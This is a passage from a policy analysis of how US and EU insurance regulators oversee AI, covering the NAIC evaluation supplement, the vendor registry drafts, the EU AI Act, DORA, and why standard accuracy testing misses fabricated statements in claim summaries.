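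| Tool | Role | Where Exhibit A counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes denying a claim | Augments | Generative, direct consumer impact |
| Vision-language model proposes a repair estimate | Augments | Generative, direct consumer impact |
| GLM sets a premium without review | Automates | GLM, direct consumer impact |
| Language model condenses a medical record | Supports | Total number of systems only |

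The last row is debatable. The definition of direct consumer impact generally excludes internal tools, but only if they do not "determine or materially affect" the outcome for a particular consumer. A summary containing a false injury can halve a settlement offer. An insurer that considers this effect would count its summary tool, while another with the same tool could follow the simpler instruction and leave it out.

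Some of the supplement's other terms also suit financial examinations better than consumer protection. "Materiality" is a dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances, and any single kitchen claim is far too small to reach it. "Inherent risk" means the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting before any controls. Excluding controls is sensible because it prevents an insurer from lowering a tool's rating by promising that an adjuster will check its work. But the definition does not mention harm to customers, so it can miss wrongly denied claims, which save the insurer money unless someone sues.

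**Exhibit B** covers governance, and regulators can use either a narrative version or a checklist. Insurers provide their written AI programme and state who maintains it, what they report to the board and how often, and who tests the systems. They also explain whether the testers are independent of the developers and how they judge whether they could reverse a system's actions. In the checklist, insurers cite the document and page that support each answer, so an examiner can check whether the policy exists.

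It is harder to establish whether the company follows the policy. Imsirovic, the AM Best analyst, told the regulators in August that insurers mostly describe their AI governance to AM Best in conversation, and that AM Best has not seen much documentation. Imsirovic also said that two companies with the same policy can govern their systems very differently, and that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence of control if it never leads to any change.

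**Exhibit C** has 15 questions about each high-risk model in use. They cover the model's name and version, purpose, developer, limitations, testing and legal review, and any action regulators have taken over it. The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", but a regulator can ask for the full list of models and challenge the selection. A model that only supports decisions can be included if the insurer considers it high-risk.

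Describing one model at a time can miss changes in language-model systems, since an insurer can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models did 59% better at simulated cyberattacks when they could use ten times as much computation. A new prompt or search setting might similarly change how often a claims tool invents a fact. Imsirovic advised insurers to track their prompts, but Exhibit C has no field for them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reported that regulators were also looking at change histories and at whether a company can audit an AI-generated outcome, and records of both would help more than a version number.

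Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including aerial images, medical information, driving behaviour and voice analysis. For each type, the insurer explains how its models use the data and whether it came from an outside supplier. This works well for a pricing model that an insurer trained on known variables, but an insurer that buys access to a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what data the developer used to train it. The documents the model processes also fit the list badly. For example, the plumber's report from the kitchen claim would fit only under "other", if it fits at all.

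### Questions about errors

No field in version 5.0 mentions fabrication or hallucination, and none requires an error rate. Generative AI is a category in the Exhibit A counts and a model type in Exhibit C. Two questions come close to covering these errors. In the narrative version of Exhibit B, companies with systems that directly affect consumers should describe "how any exceptions or errors are found and resolved". In Exhibit C, companies discuss how they test a model's outputs, with accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination given as examples.

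A good examiner could learn a lot from the first of these questions. If the insurer answers that adjusters correct errors as they notice them, the examiner can ask how an adjuster would notice a false sentence in a summary without opening the file. The accuracy question is weaker, because an insurer could truthfully answer that its tool agrees with experts 95% of the time. That figure would count harmless differences of wording and invented facts alike as disagreements, and the examiner would have to know to ask for separate figures.

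Hallucination came up at the August meeting, where Gennady Stolyarov, a Nevada regulator, compared a chatbot that gives customers invented information with an agent that irreversibly deletes a company's claims data. He considered the first fundamentally correctable because an employee can step in with the right information. That is often true of a chatbot, since the customer may question the answer. It is much less true of an internal summary that the customer never sees, and I think the supplement should treat chatbot answers and internal summaries separately.

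### The pilot and the objections

Twelve states have tested the supplement since March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Their regulators met nearly every week to compare experiences. Some added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change or add questions. According to NAIC (2026) papers for July, some states had not yet sent any questions because they were waiting for a scheduled examination.

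The pilot was due to run through September, although some states might finish later. It tested whether the questions work, and companies gave their views on them in a survey. The questions did not cover how common any kind of AI error is, and the pilot could not have measured this anyway, because it used twelve different procedures and a questionnaire that states could edit.

Trade groups opposed the project from early on. In December 2025 they objected that participation was mandatory, that the pilot had no fixed length and that the answers might lead to penalties, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), whose members hold 93% of the US life industry's assets, also wanted to exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own. The regulators refused, replying that such systems still influence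 decisions, according to NAIC minutes from that month.

That reply is right, and it applies especially to claim summaries. But it is somewhat at odds with Exhibit A, where a tool that only informs an adjuster can be left out of the direct-impact count.

ACLI sent more detailed comments on version 4.0 in July 2026. Some of its requests closely match the text of version 5.0, although other comments may have contributed to the changes.

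| ACLI's request | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Leave out GLMs and similar transparent models | Includes them, but counts GLMs separately |
| Define "AI model" | Defines it as a component that learns from data |
| Drop legal work and services to agents from Exhibit A | Lists neither area |
| Let companies reuse answers given to other states | Lets regulators accept earlier answers that are still current |
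| Delete Exhibit D or limit it to high-risk systems | Keeps it, without that limit |

The dispute over GLMs is as much about workload as principle, because nearly every insurer uses them and regulators already review many of them in rate filings. ACLI cited an EIOPA analysis that, by ACLI's account, found that GLM risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than model structure. Regulators responded in version 5.0 that GLMs can also discriminate unfairly and need proper oversight.

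In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the NAIC as broadening the pilot's scope. The change may be smaller than that suggests, because ACLI had complained in July that the existing definition of an AI system could already cover pricing formulas. The new passage on machine learning seems mostly to confirm that reading, which the industry had hoped to avoid. It changes little for language models, except that examiners with limited time may now have many more regression models to read about.

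### The individual claim file

If a model invented how long a leak lasted, the error would appear in the claim file, not in any of the exhibits. Insurers had to keep claim files before they used AI. California's claims regulations, for example, require a file to contain all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim, in enough detail to reconstruct events and their dates. Machine-written summaries and extracted fields probably count as work papers, although the regulations predate them.

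An examiner can spot the false sentence by comparing the letter with the plumber's report. To find out where it came from, the examiner would also need the extracted fields, the passages the software retrieved, the prompt and the model version. Insurers can store all of this cheaply. Without these records, they may correct the one letter but not the cause of the error.

Examiners see such files only in samples. If 1% of a company's claim files contain a consequential fabrication, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and the examiner still has to compare the summary with its sources to detect it. Finding one may have few consequences. Under the model act on claims settlement, a violation generally has to be flagrant and in conscious disregard of the law, or frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. The NAIC's handbook for market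 conduct examiners has long used a benchmark error rate of 7% for claims, so a tool that put a false statement into 4% of files could stay below it.

### EIOPA's Opinion

EIOPA's August 2025 Opinion on AI governance and risk management is addressed to national supervisors and does not bind insurers directly. Like the Model Bulletin, it contains no new law and explains how existing rules apply, in this case mainly Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive and DORA. It covers AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including those used for car damage estimates, claim summaries, fraud screening and commercial property underwriting.

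Insurers should first assess the risk of each system. They should consider how sensitive the data is, how many customers are affected, whether any of them are vulnerable, how independently the system acts and whether customers or only employees use it. They should also consider the effect on their own finances and legal obligations. They then choose controls in proportion to the risk. For example, if a model is hard to explain, insurers can compensate with closer human oversight or technical limits on what the model may do.

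This flexibility makes sense for a sector that uses both simple regressions and language models. But as with the bulletin, an internal tool may look safer than it is, and insurers mostly use generative AI internally.

An insurer's board remains responsible for how the company uses AI, and the company should set out its approach in a written policy. The compliance, audit and actuarial functions each have a role in governance. Insurers should also keep records of training data, test data and modelling methods so that others can trace and reproduce results.

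Reproducing results is a reasonable aim for a pricing formula, which returns the same premium for the same driver every time. A language model may give different answers to the same input, as Dsouza and colleagues found when they gave agents the same underwriting tasks several times. An insurer that buys its model also rarely has the training data to document. For such systems, a stored copy of each input and output is more useful than a description of the method, because a supervisor can check what the model wrote without reproducing it.

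Two years after the Opinion's publication, which would be August 2027, EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors apply it. Until then, practice may vary a good deal between countries.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

In US examinations, the insurer decides which models are high-risk, whereas the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. The only entry written specifically for insurance is point 5(c), which covers "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance.

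| Use | High-risk under point 5(c)? |
|---|---|
| Pricing one person's life or health cover | Yes |
| Extracting facts from a life applicant's medical file | Depends on an exemption |
| Pricing car, home or business property cover | No |
| Deciding a claim, including a private health claim | No |
| Valuing damage or screening claims for fraud | No |

The Act's drafters gave priority to access because they thought a person who cannot get life or health cover may suffer serious exclusion. That is a good reason to include underwriting but a weaker one for leaving out health claims, since a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment has cover but cannot use it.

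The exemption in the second row matters most for language models. A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment done by a person. A tool that copies blood pressure readings from a medical file into a form could qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their health. A tool that writes a summary describing an applicant as a high cardiac risk is probably profiling.

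The distinction is understandable, but it doesn't reflect the risk of fabrication. A model can invent a blood pressure reading as easily as an opinion, and an underwriter may be less likely to question the number. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for the classification in 2026 (BSA, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines*, 2026), so insurers and their suppliers were still waiting for final guidance mid-year.

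For high-risk systems, the Act requires more than either set of insurance guidance does. Providers must supply technical documentation, manage risks, test accuracy and build in automatic logging. Insurers that use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log for some biometric systems but not for insurance, so a log might record when a model summarised a medical file but not the summary itself. Six months is also short for life insurance, where a false statement about an applicant may not cause a problem until the family makes a claim decades later. Other financial rules may require the insurer to keep its records for longer.

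None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, the deadline Tech Jacks Solutions gives. Under the Act's transition rule, systems already on the market by the start date are generally subject to these duties only if their design later changes significantly. Insurers and supervisors may disagree about whether replacing the underlying language model is such a change. I think it usually is, because a new model can alter every statement the system produces.

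### New state measures and federal pre-emption

Several US states are going further than the NAIC's common texts. Colorado already has its own rules on algorithmic discrimination in insurance, and Connecticut's insurance department has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026). Alston & Bird reported that the NAIC is also working on a registry of companies that supply models and data to insurers.

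California is surveying insurers about their use of AI. Responses are due by 30 December 2026, and the state has scheduled a workshop for 15 December. It has also finalised a rule requiring insurers to assess how AI, climate risks and cyber threats could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). Such an assessment might detect a reserving model that misjudges thousands of claims, but it is unlikely to detect a single false sentence about one customer.

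The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months after the order, states were passing more such laws and Congress had stalled.

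State insurance regulation has unusual protection from such efforts. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute does not override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to that business. Courts have also read the Act as protecting state insurance regulation from challenges that it burdens interstate commerce. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the Justice Department would need another legal ground to challenge a law such as a state's claims-practices act.

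The protection is strongest for the older insurance statutes, and the Model Bulletin benefits because it interprets those statutes. A general state AI law that covers insurers among other companies has less protection because its purpose is not to regulate insurance. Congress could remove the protection by passing an AI law that expressly names insurance.

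## Models supplied by outside companies

Few insurers train their own large language models. State insurance departments license insurers, but usually not the companies that build AI models. An insurer that sends a homeowner a letter with a made-up figure for how long a leak lasted may have had no part in building the model that produced the figure, and may not know which model it was.

### From developer to insurer

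A developer such as OpenAI or Alibaba trains the model. A software vendor builds a claims or underwriting product around it by writing the prompts, choosing how the product searches documents and adding any automatic checks. The insurer connects the product to its files and decides what its staff may do with the results. Some insurers contract directly with a developer, and a cloud company often runs the model for the others.

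| Company | What it can usually see | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, model weights, its own test results | The model, on general tasks |
| Software vendor | Prompts, search settings, name of the model | The whole product, on sample files |
| Insurer | Plumber's report, letter, customer's complaint | The product's output, on real claims |

The insurer is best placed to discover errors in the model's output, such as a statement about three weeks that the plumber never made. But usually only the vendor can change the prompt, and only the developer can retrain the model.

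Developers rarely let customers inspect their training data, which they treat as a trade secret and which is far too large for an insurer to read. This would be a serious obstacle to checking a pricing formula, because an actuary who has the data can re-estimate the weights and compare them. It matters less for fabrication, since nobody could tell from the training text that the model would invent how long a leak lasted in a particular claim. The data could, however, show whether the model had already seen the questions in a test that the vendor advertises.

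### Old outputs and unannounced changes

Suppose the homeowner complains and the insurer runs the file through the tool again. If the model gives a 90% probability to "not stated" and 10% to "21 days", a single rerun will most likely produce the right answer, and the insurer may conclude that an employee made the mistake. Ten reruns would have only a 65% chance of producing the invented figure at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Some services let customers reduce this randomness, but small rounding differences on the server can still change an answer. Once the developer retires the model, nobody else can rerun it unless its weights are public.

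Developers often offer a hosted model under a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and a general name, which refers to whichever version is newest. A vendor that uses the general name can get a new model without changing its own code, and its customers may not be told. A dated name keeps the model fixed, but the vendor can still change the prompt or the search.

For example, an insurer might approve a tool whose prompt includes an instruction to write "not stated" when a document gives no duration. If other customers complain about empty fields, the vendor might change the instruction to "complete every field". The model's version number would stay the same, but the tool would be much more likely to invent a duration. The insurer approved a combination of model, prompt, search and settings, and a change to any of them can invalidate that approval. Coverage Cat's test showed how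 much instructions matter, since a more specific template removed nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5.5's failures.

An insurer that runs an open model such as Qwen on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes. The supplier cannot retire that version or change it without notice, but the insurer has to run and secure the system itself.

### Contracts under the Model Bulletin

Under the Model Bulletin, an insurer that buys an AI system should investigate the supplier and its product well enough to ensure that the resulting decisions meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself. "Where appropriate and available", its contracts should allow it to audit the supplier or receive audit reports, and should require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The insurer should use these rights. Examiners can ask to see the contracts, the initial investigation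 and any audits.

Because the bulletin uses the word "available," an insurer whose supplier refuses an audit has not necessarily failed to meet the bulletin's expectations. An audit right also normally binds only the company that signed the contract, so a right to audit a vendor does not give access to the developer's records. The standard reports that technology companies give customers, such as SOC 2 reports, mainly concern information security, so a tool could pass such an audit even if one in ten of its letters gave an invented leak duration.

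The contract terms that would help most with fabrication are advance notice of changes to the model or prompt, a fixed model version, stored copies of inputs and outputs, and permission to run test files. These terms are fairly modest, and none requires access to training data. The bulletin mentions only audits and cooperation, so an insurer has to negotiate for the rest.

### The proposed vendor registry

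The NAIC has also been trying to oversee vendors more directly. The first draft of its proposal, published in December 2025 and reprinted in the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) papers, would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their models or data for decisions that directly affect consumers. Vendors would also have had to document their governance and give regulators test results and change logs on request. When the working group presented the draft, commenters were already worried about the cost to smaller vendors, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* (2025).

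Twenty-three parties submitted written comments, and many opposed mandatory registration. In March 2026 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting. Its chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, told the parent committee that "registry" was a better description than a registration process, according to minutes in the papers for the NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). The resulting text, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), came in July and was much narrower.

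| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of insurance | All | Property and casualty |
| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, fraud detection, marketing, reviews of medical treatment | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required before use | Voluntary |
| Who vouches for governance each year | A senior officer | A senior leader with technical expertise |
| Defect reporting by model vendors | Part of the required documentation | Not listed |

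Registration is described as voluntary, but if a vendor withholds information that a regulator requests, the regulator may bar insurers in that state from using the vendor's product for pricing or underwriting. A registered vendor must attest every year that its products comply with insurance law wherever insurers use them.

Registered vendors would have to notify the registry of "material modifications" to a model. The draft provides access for regulators but does not mention access for insurers, so an insurer might still have to rely on its contract to learn that a model it uses has changed.

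The comment period ended on 5 August. The working group discussed the draft a week later, and the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records no adoption. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) page lists the group's next meeting for 16 November, but the outcome of that meeting is unclear. Adoption would not by itself give a state power over vendors, and according to the draft, some states may need new laws to keep vendors' information confidential. This first phase covers neither claims nor fraud detection, so it would not apply to the tools that produced the made-up door dent and leak duration.

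### Coverage of general-purpose developers

The July draft does not mention developers of general-purpose models. It defines an underwriting model as a simplified representation of how risk characteristics and exposures relate to expected insurance outcomes, designed to inform or automate underwriting decisions. A vendor's underwriting agent might fit that definition, but GPT-6 Astra on its own almost certainly does not, because OpenAI did not design it to represent insurance risk.

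The draft may also cover outside companies through its definition of underwriting data, which includes output from other companies' models when it becomes an input to an underwriting model. If a language model extracts the age of a roof from a survey and an underwriting model uses that age, the extracted number is arguably underwriting data, and the company that sells the extraction tool is arguably a data vendor. Calling the language model's developer a data vendor would be a stretch, because the developer doesn't know its model is being used for this purpose.

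Treating the tool's seller as a data vendor would be useful, because the documentation for data covers accuracy and an "auditable data lineage". A proper lineage would trace the roof's age to a page of the survey, which would be impossible if the age were invented.

The December draft was somewhat broader, covering any unlicensed private organisation that "engages with an insurer" to supply models for the listed functions. It would probably have included a developer with a direct contract for claims work, but not one that sold only to the insurer's software vendor. Under the July text, the framework does not in practice cover general-purpose developers.

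### Responsibility without access

Both drafts leave insurers responsible for complying with the law, whoever built the model. There is a strong case for this, because the customer chose the insurer and usually has no contract with the vendor. If insurers could pass the blame to vendors, they would have a reason to buy the least transparent product available. The insurer also decides how to use the model and holds the documents that would expose a false statement.

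In letters published by the NAIC, insurers mostly accept this principle but object to the requirements regulators would base on it. Gyger and Bayerle (2026), writing for the American Council of Life Insurers in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, warned that companies selling general technology might stop serving insurers if they had to register, and that smaller insurers would have less leverage to persuade them to stay.

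In another letter in the collection, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) makes the best case that the evidence is unobtainable. Many vendors rely on underlying technology that they do not control or cannot fully document. Even with a cooperative vendor and a generous audit clause, an insurer may therefore not get an answer, because the vendor doesn't have one. APCIA also objected that insurers would lose access to tools if vendors chose not to register, a decision that insurers cannot control.

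The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, told regulators that it wanted developers to supply standard disclosures and insurers to hear about any concerns that regulators raise with a vendor. If one state found that a summary tool was reporting injuries that weren't in the records, every insurer using the tool would benefit from knowing.

Insurers probably have more leverage over some suppliers than others. At the February meeting, Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said a claims software company had told federal antitrust investigators that insurers held enormous economic power over it. Everson added that insurers had required vendors to develop special software for them. An insurer with that much influence could surely get a vendor to give notice of changes, but a regional insurer is unlikely to have similar influence over OpenAI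 or Google.

Vendors mainly worry that disclosure would expose their intellectual property. Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that supplies insurers with data and analysis, told the working group that a model can take years to develop and that not every state keeps filings confidential. A competitor that obtained a complete pricing formula could copy it. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share material marked confidential only with states that have the authority to protect it, which partly addresses the vendors' concern.

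The trade-secret argument is much weaker when the concern is fabrication. To check whether a plumber reported a three-week leak, an insurer needs the plumber's report and the tool's output, both of which it should already have, but not the model's weights. The vendor might reasonably regard its prompts as secret, but it can announce that a prompt has changed without publishing the wording.

Insurers have a better argument for being told when a product changes, because otherwise they cannot know when to retest it. The Committee of Annuity Insurers pointed out that the industry has no accepted standard for what counts as a "material change". Regulators could perhaps set a threshold for pricing models based on how far premiums move. Setting one for language models is harder, because deleting one sentence from the prompt may matter more than installing a new version. Requiring notice of every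 change would avoid the need to define "material", but it would produce many notices about trivial edits.

Some of the proposed exemptions would exclude language models almost entirely. AHIP, a health insurance trade group, asked regulators to exempt general-purpose providers, naming ChatGPT and Gemini, and to cover only predictive models, which it believes pose most of the risks to consumers. Blue Cross Blue Shield proposed nearly the opposite, a definition focused on AI systems that generate original output or recommendations. The American InsurTech Council suggested a safe harbour for vendors that serve several industries and do less than a quarter of their business in insurance. This would presumably protect every major developer.

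The NAIC's consumer representatives wanted every vendor that does business with an insurer to complete a simple registration. They argued that neither the vendor nor the insurer may know at the outset how the insurer will use the product. This is particularly true of a language model, which an insurer might buy to summarise emails and later use on medical records.

### EU rules for technology suppliers

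DORA, which has applied since January 2025, also leaves insurers fully responsible for services they buy, but it is stricter about contracts than the Model Bulletin. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the insurer and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. It must also set performance targets, require the supplier to give notice of developments that could materially affect its ability to meet them, and provide for an exit. A supplier's refusal to accept these terms doesn't excuse an EU insurer for leaving them out.

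DORA sets stricter contract rules for tools that support a critical function. Whether a claims summary tool does so is a matter of judgment. A function counts as critical if its defective performance would materially impair an insurer's compliance with financial services law, so an insurer that relies heavily on such a tool would struggle to argue that the stricter rules don't apply.

DORA's main purpose is to protect insurers from outages, cyberattacks and excessive dependence on a supplier. A tool can meet every target for speed and availability and still return a false leak duration. The insurer could add a target for unsupported statements, but DORA does not specifically require one.

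European authorities also oversee some suppliers directly. Their first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to give documentation to businesses that build AI systems with it. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, input limits and licence, along with the type and origin of its training data. It should allow those businesses to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. The minimum contents do not include an error rate.

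Only those who integrate the model into a system have a right to this documentation. An insurer can therefore get it when building its own claims tool, but has to ask the vendor when buying a finished one. Developers of free, open-source models generally do not have to provide it unless the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risk as the Act defines it.

A stronger provision applies to high-risk systems, including those that price life and health cover for individuals. The company providing the system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This could give an insurer building its own underwriting system much better access than the general documentation does. The provision will not apply until December 2027 and does not cover claims tools.

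### The same error at many insurers

Applicants who are wrongly turned down by one insurer usually try another. Suppose the furniture workshop applies to three insurers, and each one's model has a 5% chance of wrongly inferring from the words "restore antique furniture" that the workshop has a lacquer spray booth. All three will make this error in one in 8,000 cases (0.05³) if their errors are independent, but in one in 20 if they use the same model and it always responds to those words in the same way. The owner will probably conclude that insurers in general consider the workshop a bad risk.

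In practice, the result would fall between the two, because insurers use different prompts and a model's answers vary. But using models from different developers may help less than expected. In Tan and colleagues' test, 39% of the fake photographs got past all four vision-language models, even though the models came from different families. The models missed 56% of the fakes on average, so if their errors had been independent, at most about 10% (0.56⁴) would have got past all four.

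Correlated errors also make averages less reassuring. If n insurers each have an error with the same standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average error is

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If 50 insurers' estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error is about 14% of σ, because high and low estimates mostly cancel out. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is still 71% of σ. A widely used model that tends to exaggerate injuries could raise reserves or lower settlement offers across much of the market, while each insurer's figures look normal beside its competitors'.

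An advantage of sharing a model is that one correction can help every insurer that uses it, but only if the insurer that finds the error reports it and the vendor tells the others. The July draft drops the December draft's request for documentation of how model vendors report and fix defects.

The proposed registry would show regulators which insurers had bought each registered product. But if five vendors built their products on the same language model, the registry would list them as five separate suppliers. EU supervisors are more likely to notice the shared model, because the registers that insurers keep under DORA must include subcontractors that effectively underpin a critical service.

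## Testing for accuracy, and whether it finds fabrication

An insurer that can't inspect a supplier's model can still test what the model writes. Regulators in the United States and the European Union expect this testing, but mostly let the insurer decide what to measure and what result is good enough. Most of the methods the rules mention were developed for models that return a number or a category, and they can easily miss an invented sentence.

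### Accuracy duties without a pass mark

States can alter the wording of the Model Bulletin that the NAIC (2023) adopted. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) leaves out the general rule that decisions must not be inaccurate. Instead, it says decisions must not amount to unfair or deceptive practices or lead to excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates. Denying the kitchen claim because of an invented three-week leak could still be an unfair claims practice, but the department would have to show more than that the letter was wrong. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner’s Bulletin # B-0003-26* (2026) keeps the rule against inaccurate decisions and encourages insurers to test for errors and bias, without prescribing how.

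Connecticut's version of the bulletin gives more detail on testing methods. Insurers should validate, test and retest their AI systems "as necessary". They can compare a model's results on unseen data before launch with its results afterwards, or compare its output with experts' judgement. For predictive models, the bulletin also lists repeatability, drift and robustness (how well a model handles unusual or altered input). Examiners can ask for any thresholds "adopted or used by the Insurer", but the department does not set them. Testing should also suit the type of system, predictive or generative, but the bulletin does not explain how the tests should differ.

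The draft examination questions in the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* cover the frequency, scope and method of testing, for systems the insurer bought or built. They create no new requirements for the insurer's AI programme. An insurer that tested a system only once, before launch, on 50 files could answer the question by saying so, though a good examiner would follow up.

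Under EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), insurers should set their own levels of accuracy and robustness and make sure their systems, including those they buy, keep performing consistently. They should test uses with a high impact on customers or solvency before release and continue testing afterwards. They should also consider a system's connections to other AI systems, which is sensible because a summary tool's mistake can become a fraud model's input. An annex of voluntary examples suggests recording the level of performance the insurer considers satisfactory, which would at least let a supervisor ask why it chose that level.

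EIOPA gives accuracy and recall as examples of measures. For a summary, recall is the share of the file's important facts that it includes. Invented facts don't lower recall, but they do lower precision:

precision = statements that the file supports ÷ all statements in the summary.

Suppose a medical summary contains all 19 important facts in the record and adds a 2019 back injury that isn't in the record. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 95%. An insurer that measured only recall would report a perfect result.

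Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. Providers must tell customers, in the instructions for use, the system's accuracy levels and the measures used. Under Article 9, they must also test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define in advance. These requirements are stricter than the insurance guidance. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, and a provider can still choose a measure that does not detect fabrication.

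Article 15 also addresses feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased output. This could matter if an invented injury enters the data that later trains an underwriting model. But among insurance uses, the article mainly affects life and health underwriting and pricing, and only from December 2027.

In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, on modelling, calls for actuaries to check that a model suits its purpose and to validate its output, for example against historical results or another model. If someone else built the model, they should make a reasonable attempt to understand how it works and what its limitations are. The standard sets no general error limit. It binds only actuaries, so it may apply to one who uses a language model to extract injury severity for a reserve calculation, but not to a claims adjuster who reads a summary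 of the same file.

A separate standard on data quality calls for actuaries to review data for reasonableness and consistency, but not to audit it. "Leak duration: 21 days" would probably pass this review because it is a plausible length of time in the right field, and nothing else in the database contradicts it.

### Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing

On 4 December 2026, Rodriguez reported that Connecticut had proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and that insurers would need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed, whether it would become a binding regulation or another bulletin interpreting existing law, and whether the tests would cover false statements.

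Insurance commissioner Josh Hershman had explained some of the thinking in July on *Break Some Dishes* (2026), a podcast episode from the insurance software company Zinnia. He said that the bulletin "just says testing", and that this had left insurers unsure what regulators wanted and led some to hold back new tools. That is slightly unfair to Connecticut's own version, which suggests methods but doesn't specify how many files to test or how many errors would be too many.

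Hershman was considering using statistics to check compliance with three or four existing laws, such as those on fair claims handling and illegal discrimination. If the department found an unusual pattern, it would ask for the business reason, but the pattern alone would not prove a violation. If the December proposal takes this approach, the department could find that a tool had led to far more denials of water claims, but probably not that one homeowner's leak duration was invented.

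The power to halt unauthorised actions would help if an agent started paying claims without permission. It would not have stopped the kitchen letter, because the insurer had authorised the tool to draft letters and an adjuster approved this one. But once someone finds the error, switching off the tool quickly would limit how many other customers are affected.

Hershman also encouraged insurers to move quickly on uses that involve no decisions, and included writing letters to consumers among them. This seems too relaxed, since a letter can give an invented fact as the reason for a denial. The department's own routine is more careful, because its staff can ask Microsoft's Copilot about long financial documents and then check the answers against them.

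### Why ordinary validation misses invented text

To validate a predictive model, an analyst typically holds back part of the past data, runs the model on it, and compares the predictions with what happened. The analyst can also check calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the claims given a 20% probability of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. After launch, drift statistics show whether new cases or scores differ from the old ones.

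Accurate summaries of the same claim can be worded differently, so a test that counts words matching an expert's reference summary can score a false summary above a true one. Suppose the reference reads "Plumber found corrosion on the joint; duration not stated." If the model writes "Plumber found corrosion on the joint; duration 21 days", the duration is invented, but seven of the nine words match the reference. If it writes "The fitting was rusty and the report gives no timescale", the summary is accurate, but the only word in common is "the".

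There is often no later outcome to check a generated statement against either. Insurers can eventually compare a storm model's forecast with the actual losses, and a repair estimate with the garage's bill, but they have no such check for a sentence about a back injury in 2019. Dashboards like Allianz's, which compare a tool's output with claim outcomes, don't provide one when an adjuster has accepted the error.

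Measuring calibration requires a probability for each statement, which ordinary prose doesn't include. An insurer can ask the model to add confidence scores and check those, but the scores may be misleading. In Tan and colleagues' photograph test, for example, GPT-5.1 was right less often at its highest confidence level than at a lower one.

Drift statistics are more useful than they might seem, provided the insurer applies them to extracted fields. A common one, the population stability index, compares the share of cases in each category at launch, eᵢ, with the current share, aᵢ:

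PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

Suppose a tool enters "not stated" for leak duration in 40% of files at launch. The vendor then changes the prompt to require an answer in every field, and the share falls to 2%. With two categories, "stated" and "not stated", the index is about 1.3. Analysts often treat anything above 0.25 as a large shift, so the insurer would know something had changed before anyone opened a file.

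The Connecticut Insurance Department defines drift more narrowly, as a decline in performance caused by differences between the training data and the data in use. A changed prompt arguably falls outside that definition, even if it doubles the number of fabrications. A drift statistic also won't detect a tool that has fabricated durations at the same rate since launch, because the rate has not changed.

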